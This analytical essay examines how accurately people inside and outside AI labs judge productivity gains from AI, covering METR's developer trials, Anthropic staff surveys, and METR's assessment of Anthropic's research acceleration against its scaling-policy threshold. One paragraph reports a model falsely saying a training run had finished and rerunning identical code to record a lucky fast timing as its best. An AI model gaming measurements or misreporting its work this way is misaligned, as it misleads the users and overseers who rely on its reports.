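If practice is what counts, outsiders start getting it on release day, and a few start earlier. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes customers who had Claude Opus 4.6 some days before the public. The legal AI company Harvey ran its own benchmark, on which the model scored 90.2%, and had experienced lawyers try it as well. The app-building company bolt.new kept its testers from sharing early impressions so that they wouldn't influence each other. One of its developers had a bug that the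 previous model had failed to fix at least five times, and Opus 4.6 found the cause on the first attempt. The article is advertising, so it features satisfied customers, but it does suggest that people can learn a good deal in a few days if they bring hard problems of their own and remember how earlier models failed at them.

By the time outsiders have used a model for months, insiders may have moved on to its successor, but they won't have used the successor for long. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for only about six weeks when the company published the model's system card. Much of what they had learned from older models was also going out of date, since staff in the 2025 study already called the limit of what they could delegate a "moving target". On questions that take a long time to answer, such as whether AI-written code is still easy to maintain a year later, an outside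 company with long experience of released models may know more than a lab that has just switched to a new one.

Outsiders also use models for more varied work. Anthropic's transcripts came from a coding agent, and even the company's non-technical employees used it mostly for debugging. Such work may be a poor guide to work outside the lab. The company's 2026 analysis suggests that knowing a subject makes people more successful with Claude. If so, a tax lawyer who spends a week with a released model could well learn more about how it handles tax law than an engineer who has used it for months.

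## How accurately do people judge what AI does for their own work?

An engineer can know a model's strengths and weaknesses well and still misjudge how much time it saves. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial from early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 experienced programmers on real work, with and without AI. The tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show what AI does for programmers now. It is still useful because the participants also estimated how much faster AI had made them, and the researchers could compare those estimates with the recorded times.

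### The trial of early 2025

Each developer listed tasks for an open-source project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each one. They were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because they had defined every task before the draw, AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

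The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

Experts who read a detailed description of the trial did even worse. The 34 economists predicted, on average, that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%, even though Becker and colleagues paid more for accurate forecasts. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier AI companies.

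The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI (1 would be a perfect correlation). But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Developers had to compare the time they spent with a guess at how long the task would otherwise have taken.

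Screen recordings show how a developer might mistake a slower method for a faster one. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and sitting idle. Some found working with AI less tiring. Work that involves less typing may well feel shorter, though the evidence that developers were trading speed for ease was mixed.

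The researchers found no clear improvement with practice over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, but lab staff have used AI tools for far longer. The participants also had an unusual advantage over the AI, because they had worked on their projects for five years on average and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true in general.

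### The follow-up

In August 2025 the researchers began a second trial with newer tools, involving ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits' time by 4% (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Each result is consistent with no effect, but the real gain was probably larger than both figures because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data.

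Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. If a developer has one job like that and another on which AI saves no time, and submits only the second, the trial will record no gain even though AI saves the developer 18 hours on the first. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people more selective.

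The developers who took part also made the measurements less reliable. One finished none of the tasks they were supposed to do without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR concluded that AI had probably sped up these developers more than it did in early 2025, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

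One of the developers reluctant to work without AI compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Their reluctance doesn't necessarily mean that AI makes them much faster, because people can also prefer a tool that makes work easier. In the first trial, many developers kept using Cursor although AI had slowed the group down.

So the experiment became less reliable just as programmers began to report large gains, and researchers had to depend more on surveys. In public studies, surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments. Timing may explain part of the difference, since most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

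### Why speed exceeds value

The technical workers in METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, reported a median speed uplift of 3x but a value uplift of only 1.4x to 2x. The speed and value figures can differ this much because people do different work once AI makes some tasks quicker.

A footnote in the survey gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic spends the other 36 hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed uplift is 156/40, or 3.9. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the academic has produced no more value than they would have without AI.

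The answer depends on how the question is worded. If the academic is asked how long this week's work would have taken without AI, the answer is 3.9 times as long. If the question is how much AI speeds up the work the academic would have done anyway, the answer is 1, meaning no speedup, because the academic would not have built the website without AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have been answering the first question, which would lead them to overstate their gains.

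Value uplift can be larger than speed uplift. AI may make possible an important project that no one could have attempted before, and a question about time saved would miss most of that benefit. But for most people, the minor extra tasks that AI makes easy probably outweigh such projects, and the researchers were surprised only that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

Value is also harder for respondents to think about. Two of the survey's three questions about value should have produced nearly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. For one, respondents estimated how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. For the other, they estimated what fraction of the value would have remained. A median of "between 1.4 and two" therefore reflects the wording of the questions as well as what people gained.

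METR examined the seven respondents who answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public output, and the researchers were confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more gave descriptions that did not fit what the researchers knew of agents' abilities. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but this looked more like a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge. Because these seven were chosen for their extreme answers, they can't show how far off the typical respondent was.

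METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for a bias that other people overlooked. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may simply gain less from AI. The researchers weakly favor the first explanation.

Respondents also estimated their past uplift, with a median of 1.3 times for March 2025. At that time, AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. The respondents were different people doing different work, so some may really have gained. But 1.3 is about what the trial's participants had wrongly expected, which is a reason for caution about the respondents' estimate of two times for March 2026.

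The sample may also have been unusually enthusiastic. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded, although METR's staff and their contacts were much more willing to respond.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

The results of the staff surveys in Anthropic's system cards depend on whom the company asked. An early survey covered heavy users, who reported a median productivity uplift of two times and a mean of more than three, according to wunan in *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and maintenance as well. The 16 respondents reported uplifts of 1.3 to eight times. The median was again two times, but the mean fell to about 2.5, probably because the sample included fewer enthusiasts and not because the new model was worse.

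The company said in a footnote that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but that people who hardly use a model can't have an informed opinion of it.

The Opus 4.6 survey also asked whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 respondents said this was likely or already possible. Several of the five had given other answers that were hard to square with this, such as a very low estimate of their own uplift. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 held that view.

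A short conversation was enough to change or reinterpret every positive answer. But the company did not report going back to the 11 who had said no, some of whom might have become more optimistic if asked again.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to partners in April, reports two surveys. One asked again whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Of 18 respondents, one thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months' work on the tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after it talked with the respondents, as they had last time, but it didn't hold those conversations.

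In the other survey, staff estimated their uplift compared with having no AI at all, and the geometric mean of their answers was the famous "on the order of 4×". (A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, which reduces the influence of a few huge answers.) METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, the company's chat system. One commenter compared the four with the mean of 2.5 for Opus 4.6 and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. But the two surveys used different samples and different kinds of average, so the comparison is weak evidence about the model.

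Anthropic also investigated several claims by staff, made in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. It found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was no longer clear who deserved the credit once the company had reconstructed the whole timeline. The company noted that it had mostly checked positive claims, which biases the exercise towards finding exaggeration. Even so, the staff's first impressions of what the model had done in their own work were too favourable.

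A commenter on Redwood Research's post about the survey offered a plausible reason. When people first get a new model, they think of the tasks that used to fill their day and now take minutes. They haven't yet noticed which other tasks now slow them down. If so, people's estimates should be too high in a model's first weeks and become more accurate as they use it.

Models can also mislead their users directly. The system card describes a session in which Claude reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the target for the amount completed. In another session, Claude was asked to make some code faster. It reran identical code many times to get a fast measurement by chance, then recorded an outlier as its new best. A user who believed such reports would credit the model with work it had not done.

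### Four meanings of "four times"

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated the real gain at about 1.55 times, complained mainly that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the staff had been asked. The system card did not include the question's wording or how long people had spent on it. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure "seriously" and that the figure matched its own experience, but not whether it believed the figure. It later published more about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Greenblatt welcomed.

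The wording mattered because "productivity uplift" can mean at least four things:

| Greenblatt's term | What an uplift of four would mean |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone work four times as fast, without AI |
| Parallel labour acceleration | AI is worth as much as having four times as many similar staff, without AI |
| Current work acceleration | Without AI, last week's work would have taken four weeks |
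| Fraction of work done by AI | AI did three quarters of the work |

Making every employee four times faster is worth much more than hiring three more people for each of them, because a larger staff has to divide up the work and coordinate, and some steps can only be done one after another. The current work acceleration measure has the same problem as the academic's website, because last week's work includes jobs that nobody would have done by hand. A commenter on Redwood Research's site called this measure and the fraction of work relatively useless, since both leave out how AI changes what a company does.

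The fraction of work done by AI is the easiest of the four to count and perhaps the most misleading. In an earlier post, Greenblatt guessed that if AI writes 90% of a company's code, its engineers become less than twice as productive, rather than the ten times that the percentage might suggest, because AI lets people generate large amounts of very low-value code. A reader of Redwood Research objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the code they commit, so this explanation would require code quality to have fallen a great deal.

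This objection has some weight. If Kwa (2026) is right in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* about the code that Anthropic merged just after the Mythos survey, Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 was too low. A true figure close to two would still be well short of four, but Kwa's argument gives only a lower limit.

Greenblatt's estimate also relied partly on insiders. When asked what evidence he would accept if he didn't trust the survey, he said that he talked to Anthropic employees and used the model himself. So his disagreement with the survey was partly about which insiders to ask, and how carefully.

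Other critics wanted to correct the staff's answers by the error in the 2025 trial, but the result depends on the method. One commenter suggested that the true figure might be an uplift of up to 1.5. An uplift of four means that tasks take 25% as long as they would without AI. Developers in the trial thought that tasks took 80% as long with AI, but they actually took 119% as long, which is 39 percentage points more, or about 1.5 times as much. Adding 39 points to 25% gives 64%, an uplift of about 1.6. Multiplying 25% by 1.5 gives about 37%, an uplift of 2.7. There is no good reason to prefer either method, or to assume that lab staff with much better tools make the same error as 16 open-source developers did.

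### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt cared about the definition because a true fourfold serial labour acceleration would have led him to expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. In his formula for the effect on research, given earlier, the exponents for staff speed (0.55) and computing power (0.45) add up to one because he assumes that doubling both would double the speed of research. If only the staff speed up, they spend more of their time waiting for experiments, so each doubling of their speed multiplies research progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. AI progress also depends on larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so the overall gain is smaller still.

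Both the exponent for staff speed and the uplift are uncertain, and they interact. The table shows the overall speed of AI progress for three values of the uplift, across the range of exponents that he finds at least somewhat plausible:

| Staff speed-up | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (mean for Opus 4.6) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
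| 4 (Mythos Preview survey) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Even a fourfold uplift has a modest effect at the low end of the range, but at the high end it would already have passed Anthropic's danger threshold of two. An accurate survey would therefore settle only part of the question, because the answer also depends on how badly a shortage of computing power holds back faster researchers. Researchers' own sense of their productivity is poor evidence about that.

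Greenblatt's formula does not easily produce the fortyfold uplift that Anthropic thought necessary to reach the threshold. Even with an exponent of 0.3, the formula requires only about a 21-fold uplift, and the exponent has to fall to roughly 0.25 for the requirement to reach fortyfold. Part of the difference may come from diminishing returns. Anthropic expects each further gain to need more research effort than the last, while Greenblatt's formula covers only the immediate change in speed. He noted that the AI Futures Project's public model gives a requirement of about eightfold. He asked Anthropic to publish its own model or let outsiders review it privately, since the company was relying on it to judge whether its research was becoming dangerous.

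Some readers of Redwood Research thought the formula skipped a step, because a company may not be four times as fast even if most of its employees are. A project moves at the pace of its slowest necessary stage. If AI speeds up coding but a safety review still takes two weeks, most of the time the engineers save goes to waiting. Others replied that the company could move people to the slowest stage. Greenblatt agreed with the general point about slow stages but doubted that it was the main reason the true figure was below four.

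Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure than his staff. In a February 2026 podcast quoted in the same discussion, he put the "total factor speed up" from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If he meant the overall speed of AI progress, Greenblatt's formula gives a staff speed-up of about 1.45 to 1.6, compared with a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5 in that month's staff survey. Amodei may have meant something else, but his estimate does not fit well with the idea that everyone inside the company saw enormous gains that outsiders missed. An executive who sees schedules and budgets may judge the gains more soberly than an engineer who has just finished a day's work in an hour.

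### Making the surveys more informative

The easiest improvement is to publish the exact question and ask about value instead of speed. METR also recommends using larger samples and surveying managers or researchers who study productivity, because they should give better-grounded answers than individual employees. It suggests repeating the survey with the same people to compare their forecasts of uplift with what they later report. The median respondent in METR's own survey expected a value uplift of 2.5 times by March 2027.

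Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting than a representative sample. He also wants named leaders to give their own estimates with clear definitions, and would like a third party to run the surveys at all the companies. These changes would reduce the confusion that Anthropic found among its 16 respondents. But people who are interested in forecasting AI may also share a view of where it is going, and clear definitions would not correct for that.

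Managers may not judge any better than developers. The experts in the 2025 trial had good information and none of their own work at stake, yet their estimates were further off than the developers'. Managers will probably do better only if they have records of what their teams delivered before and after a new model arrived. Such records exist inside the labs. A commenter on Redwood Research's site reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had called better internal data on research acceleration one of his priorities for the year.

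Records of what people do with AI can also set an upper limit on how much it could have helped them. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to do this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff. If such records include many jobs that nobody would have done by hand, they can give only an upper limit, but that would be enough to show that some of the most extreme claims are too high. This check matters more as the claims grow, and Anthropic's staff have more recently reported uplifts of about 12 times.

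Another check is to see what people will give up to keep AI tools. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep the tools for that month. That seems consistent with a substantial gain, but respondents didn't have to give up the money, and an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. METR suggests asking employers instead, and actually taking the tools away for a month from some of those who name a price.

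The most useful evidence would come from studies that both ask people about their uplift and measure it. As of spring 2026, the only study METR knew of that had done both for the same people and the same measure was its own trial with 16 developers. A lab could do the same with its own staff by randomly assigning some of them to work without AI, or with an older model, for a week. METR warns that randomizing people instead of tasks gives less precise results and makes it harder to recruit those who rely most on AI. An employer could solve the recruitment problem by making participation part of the job. But if the staff are right about a fourfold uplift, each engineer would produce only a quarter of their usual output during a week without AI.

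## What have measurements inside the labs shown?

A lab can also measure its pace of research without asking staff how productive they feel, by giving every new model the same tests and checking whether scores are rising faster than before. Outsiders do this with released models, but only the lab has scores for its unreleased ones. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to such records for a high-access assessment, in which an outside body gets non-public data and interviews inside a company. METR's estimates are based mainly on those records, so they are the best check so far on what insiders say about research acceleration.

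### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR said it saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, the company's analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Company staff explained the numbers in interviews.

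This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Its researchers therefore judged from records and conversation, without the months of daily use that Anthropic's staff had.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Release dates are a poor guide to a lab's progress because the lab may hold a model for months or never release it. With the internal dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

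Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when it invited METR in. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

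Anthropic kept some control over what METR studied. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this.

Anthropic had much more control over what METR could publish. METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and which findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny describes a table of things METR saw but could not discuss publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

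According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, arguing that rivals could use the details to speed up their own research. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The public got METR's conclusion instead of Anthropic's, without seeing most of the evidence for either. This is still an improvement, because METR has no models to sell and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But Anthropic supplied the data METR used, so METR's agreement with McCandlish isn't independent confirmation.

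### How solid is the figure of two?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

That estimate is a judgement based on everything METR saw. The calculation it could publish is narrower and uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A LessWrong commenter puts the newer trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which would make the earlier trend about 15 points a year.

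The interval lies well above one, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choices about how to build the index. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so combining them requires an assumption about how that difficulty is distributed. If the assumption gives the hardest tasks more weight, recent models appear to have improved by more, because they are the ones solving those tasks. Under alternative assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

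Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make part of its later rise an artefact. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the acceleration could be real even though the wider comparison makes it look smaller.

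A slow period before late 2025 would exaggerate the change too, because a normal pace looks fast after a slow one. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning the best models already get almost everything right, so these tests can measure little further improvement.

Analysts must also choose where to draw the lines on the chart. dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fitted a sudden jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay found it hard not to assume a jump because Mythos was so much better than the next model Anthropic released. As Mowshowitz noted, the unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone. But some of them share dates with public models and score within two points of them, so dprkay suspects that they are versions of those models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent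 observations than it appears to.

dprkay's own guess was that METR is right about the present, but that the pace was more like 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. A single straight line from October 2025 would hide such a change. It matters for any forecast, because a lab that has moved from 1.5 to 2 within a few months is in a different position from one that has been steady at 1.9 for a year.

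All of these numbers are for tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work. For example, an Anthropic researcher still has to decide which experiments are worth running, even if the model can now run any of them correctly.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

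The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some experiments used to seem not worth the day or two they would take, but that staff now tried far more ideas with AI's help. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration METR attributes to AI therefore comes mostly from people working with AI assistance.

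Staff did not agree on what caused the speedup. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, by dprkay's count, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. A third favoured an explanation that appears in the public text only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". These people had used the models for months and knew far more about the company than any outsider, but they still could not settle how much AI had contributed. An engineer who uses the models every day can see that an experiment took an hour to set up, but not how the company would have done over the same year without AI, with the same new colleagues and training methods.

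*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, challenges METR's 80% by comparing Anthropic's history with OpenAI's. Progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled its pace in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, and almost all of that speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to help from coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So Anthropic's speedup may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later.

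This explanation accepts that Anthropic sped up but gives a different reason. It fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. OpenAI's progress stayed on its steeper line after 2024, which suggests that a new training method can give more than a temporary boost. METR's case that AI is now the main cause rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The public report shows a change of slope, which either explanation would produce, so readers have to take METR's word on which is right.

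### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The answer matters because Anthropic has promised to treat acceleration caused by AI as a warning sign. The promise is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous abilities. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it meets two conditions:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
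2. The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In a report on the risks from its models, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, describes that rating as less confident than before because the company's best tests of research ability had saturated. Once a model passes all the tests, they can no longer show that it is incapable of something dangerous.

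The public version of the report put the speedup from AI below two, while the private version said it might be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while the plausible values for Anthropic's acceleration differ by a factor of two or more, so no measurement available to the company could have shown whether its acceleration was above or below 2. But a reader of the public sentence would have concluded that the company had checked and found its acceleration clearly below 2.

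METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR had complained that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do the whole job. METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had had only the evidence in that report. By August, the two organisations disagreed mainly about partial automation.

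Part of the disagreement comes from using different comparisons. Anthropic's public statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the company's progress with its own past. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7 if the causes multiply, or 1.8 if they add. Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as about 1.7. So even in October, Anthropic's models could have been improving twice as fast as before without AI having doubled the speed of its research.

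Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's reference period may have been a slow one for Anthropic, which would make the estimate too high. But that period lasted until October 2025, by which time staff already used Claude in most of their work, so AI may have raised the earlier rate as well, and the estimate may instead be too low. The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, and METR thinks it probable. Cotra's reading for October seems the more natural one, though the estimate could be as low as 1.3, which leaves room for doubt.

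### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra then estimated that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the people doing the research perhaps ten times faster. She noted that this was surprisingly close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff were reporting. If her inference holds, it supports the employees' claims, which many outsiders had dismissed.

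Her calculation begins with the two things that make models more capable: larger training runs and better methods. Larger runs kept growing at their old rate, so better methods had to supply the whole speedup. Suppose that larger runs normally provide a share s of progress. For the total to double, progress in methods has to accelerate by

(2 − s) / (1 − s).

That comes to 2.5 if s is a third and 3 if s is a half. Cotra estimated about 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

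Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, as in the Redwood formula with both exponents set to 0.5. Doubling the researchers' speed then multiplies progress in methods by only the square root of two. She therefore squared the acceleration in methods to find the labour uplift, and got a range of four to nine.

Finally, she allowed for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that has moved at double speed for several months has already used up many of the easier improvements, so keeping up the pace takes more labour than reaching it did. This raised her estimate from between four and nine to about ten, which she called very uncertain.

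Cotra compared a tenfold uplift to researchers thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for every day that passes outside. In Greenblatt's terms, this is a serial labour acceleration. Cotra doubted that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring more people, however many.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the labour uplift needed for several AI-driven speedups, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that larger training runs provide a third of normal progress. The columns use Cotra's exponent for labour and the two ends of the range Greenblatt found somewhat plausible.

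| Overall speedup due to AI | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 11 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 102 | 16 | 7.2 |

Every speedup in the table lies within the range that would not surprise METR, yet the labour uplift runs from less than two to more than 100. The staff's figure of 12 falls within that spread, but so would three or 50, so one version of the calculation coming close to 12 isn't strong evidence for the staff's figure.

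The staff's number is rough too. It comes from informal Slack polls in which people used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. If gains in speed exceeded gains in value at Anthropic by the same proportion as in METR's survey of technical workers, a twelvefold gain in speed would mean a gain in value, in Cotra's sense, of roughly six to eight times. That also falls within her range of four to nine, so this inference doesn't show whether the staff were right or had overstated their gains by half.

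Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its pace would take an uplift of roughly 40 times, which fits badly with both figures. If the estimate was right, an uplift of 12 times is far too small to explain what METR found, and something other than AI must have caused much of it. If AI caused most of it, Anthropic greatly underestimated what faster staff could achieve.

The calculation also assumes that all the extra labour came from AI and that computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual. Hiring weakens the first assumption, since new researchers add labour that doesn't come from Claude. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities is growing by 1.5 to two times a year. The earlier trend already included some of that growth, but if hiring has sped up, AI accounts for less of the extra labour.

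Cotra's inference is more persuasive as evidence that the uplift is large than that it is ten. If AI has doubled the pace of progress with no extra growth in computing power, even the most favourable exponent in the table requires an uplift of nearly four. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for April would then be too low for October. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the pace has doubled in this way, insiders who reported large gains would have been closer to the truth than outsiders who thought AI barely affected research, even if nobody had the right number.

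Some economists have argued that a shortage of computing power would cancel most of the benefit of faster researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that METR's result, a doubling from labour alone, rules out the strong form of this view. He still thought the shortage could become serious later, and that some better methods may only emerge in larger training runs, which faster researchers can't provide. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

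Davidson also pointed out that people who doubt AI's role still have to explain the result. If AI did not supply much extra labour, Anthropic's own research effort must have yielded more progress than anyone expected, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. A week later he published a more careful version, in which he said he was taking METR's report "at face value" and left open whether the speedup came from help with coding, better AI research or something else.

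### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but most code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

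Both companies may be right. Anthropic's models may have been more useful for research, or its teams may have reorganised their work around agents sooner. Google may also have measured something that AI helps with less, since its index and AECI are different measures and nobody has published the same calculation for both companies. Only Anthropic's figure comes from an outside assessor with internal data. In a late November interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been talking about the newest work, or the company's view may have changed within two months.

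In October, one lab said AI was accelerating its research and another said it was not, which makes it hard to treat insiders as if they all agreed. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, is at least compatible with a speedup at only some of them.

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI than about what they gain from it. The figure mentioned earlier, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, measures use. dprkay took another measure of use from a graph in OpenAI's report on research acceleration. On 15 August, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day, twice as much as on 10 July.

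Companies don't usually spend that much on something they consider useless, so the figure is some evidence that OpenAI expects a large return, but it doesn't show how large the return has been. The 90th percentile describes heavy users, and a researcher who leaves ten agents running overnight on a bad idea uses as much AI as one whose agents find something. dprkay added that such growth can't last. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the listed price, spending per researcher could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. Cheaper ways of running the models might prolong the growth by a few months. If uplift depends on ever larger spending, a trend that insiders experience as steady could slow for financial reasons, which executives would foresee before engineers did.

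### Eight times as much code

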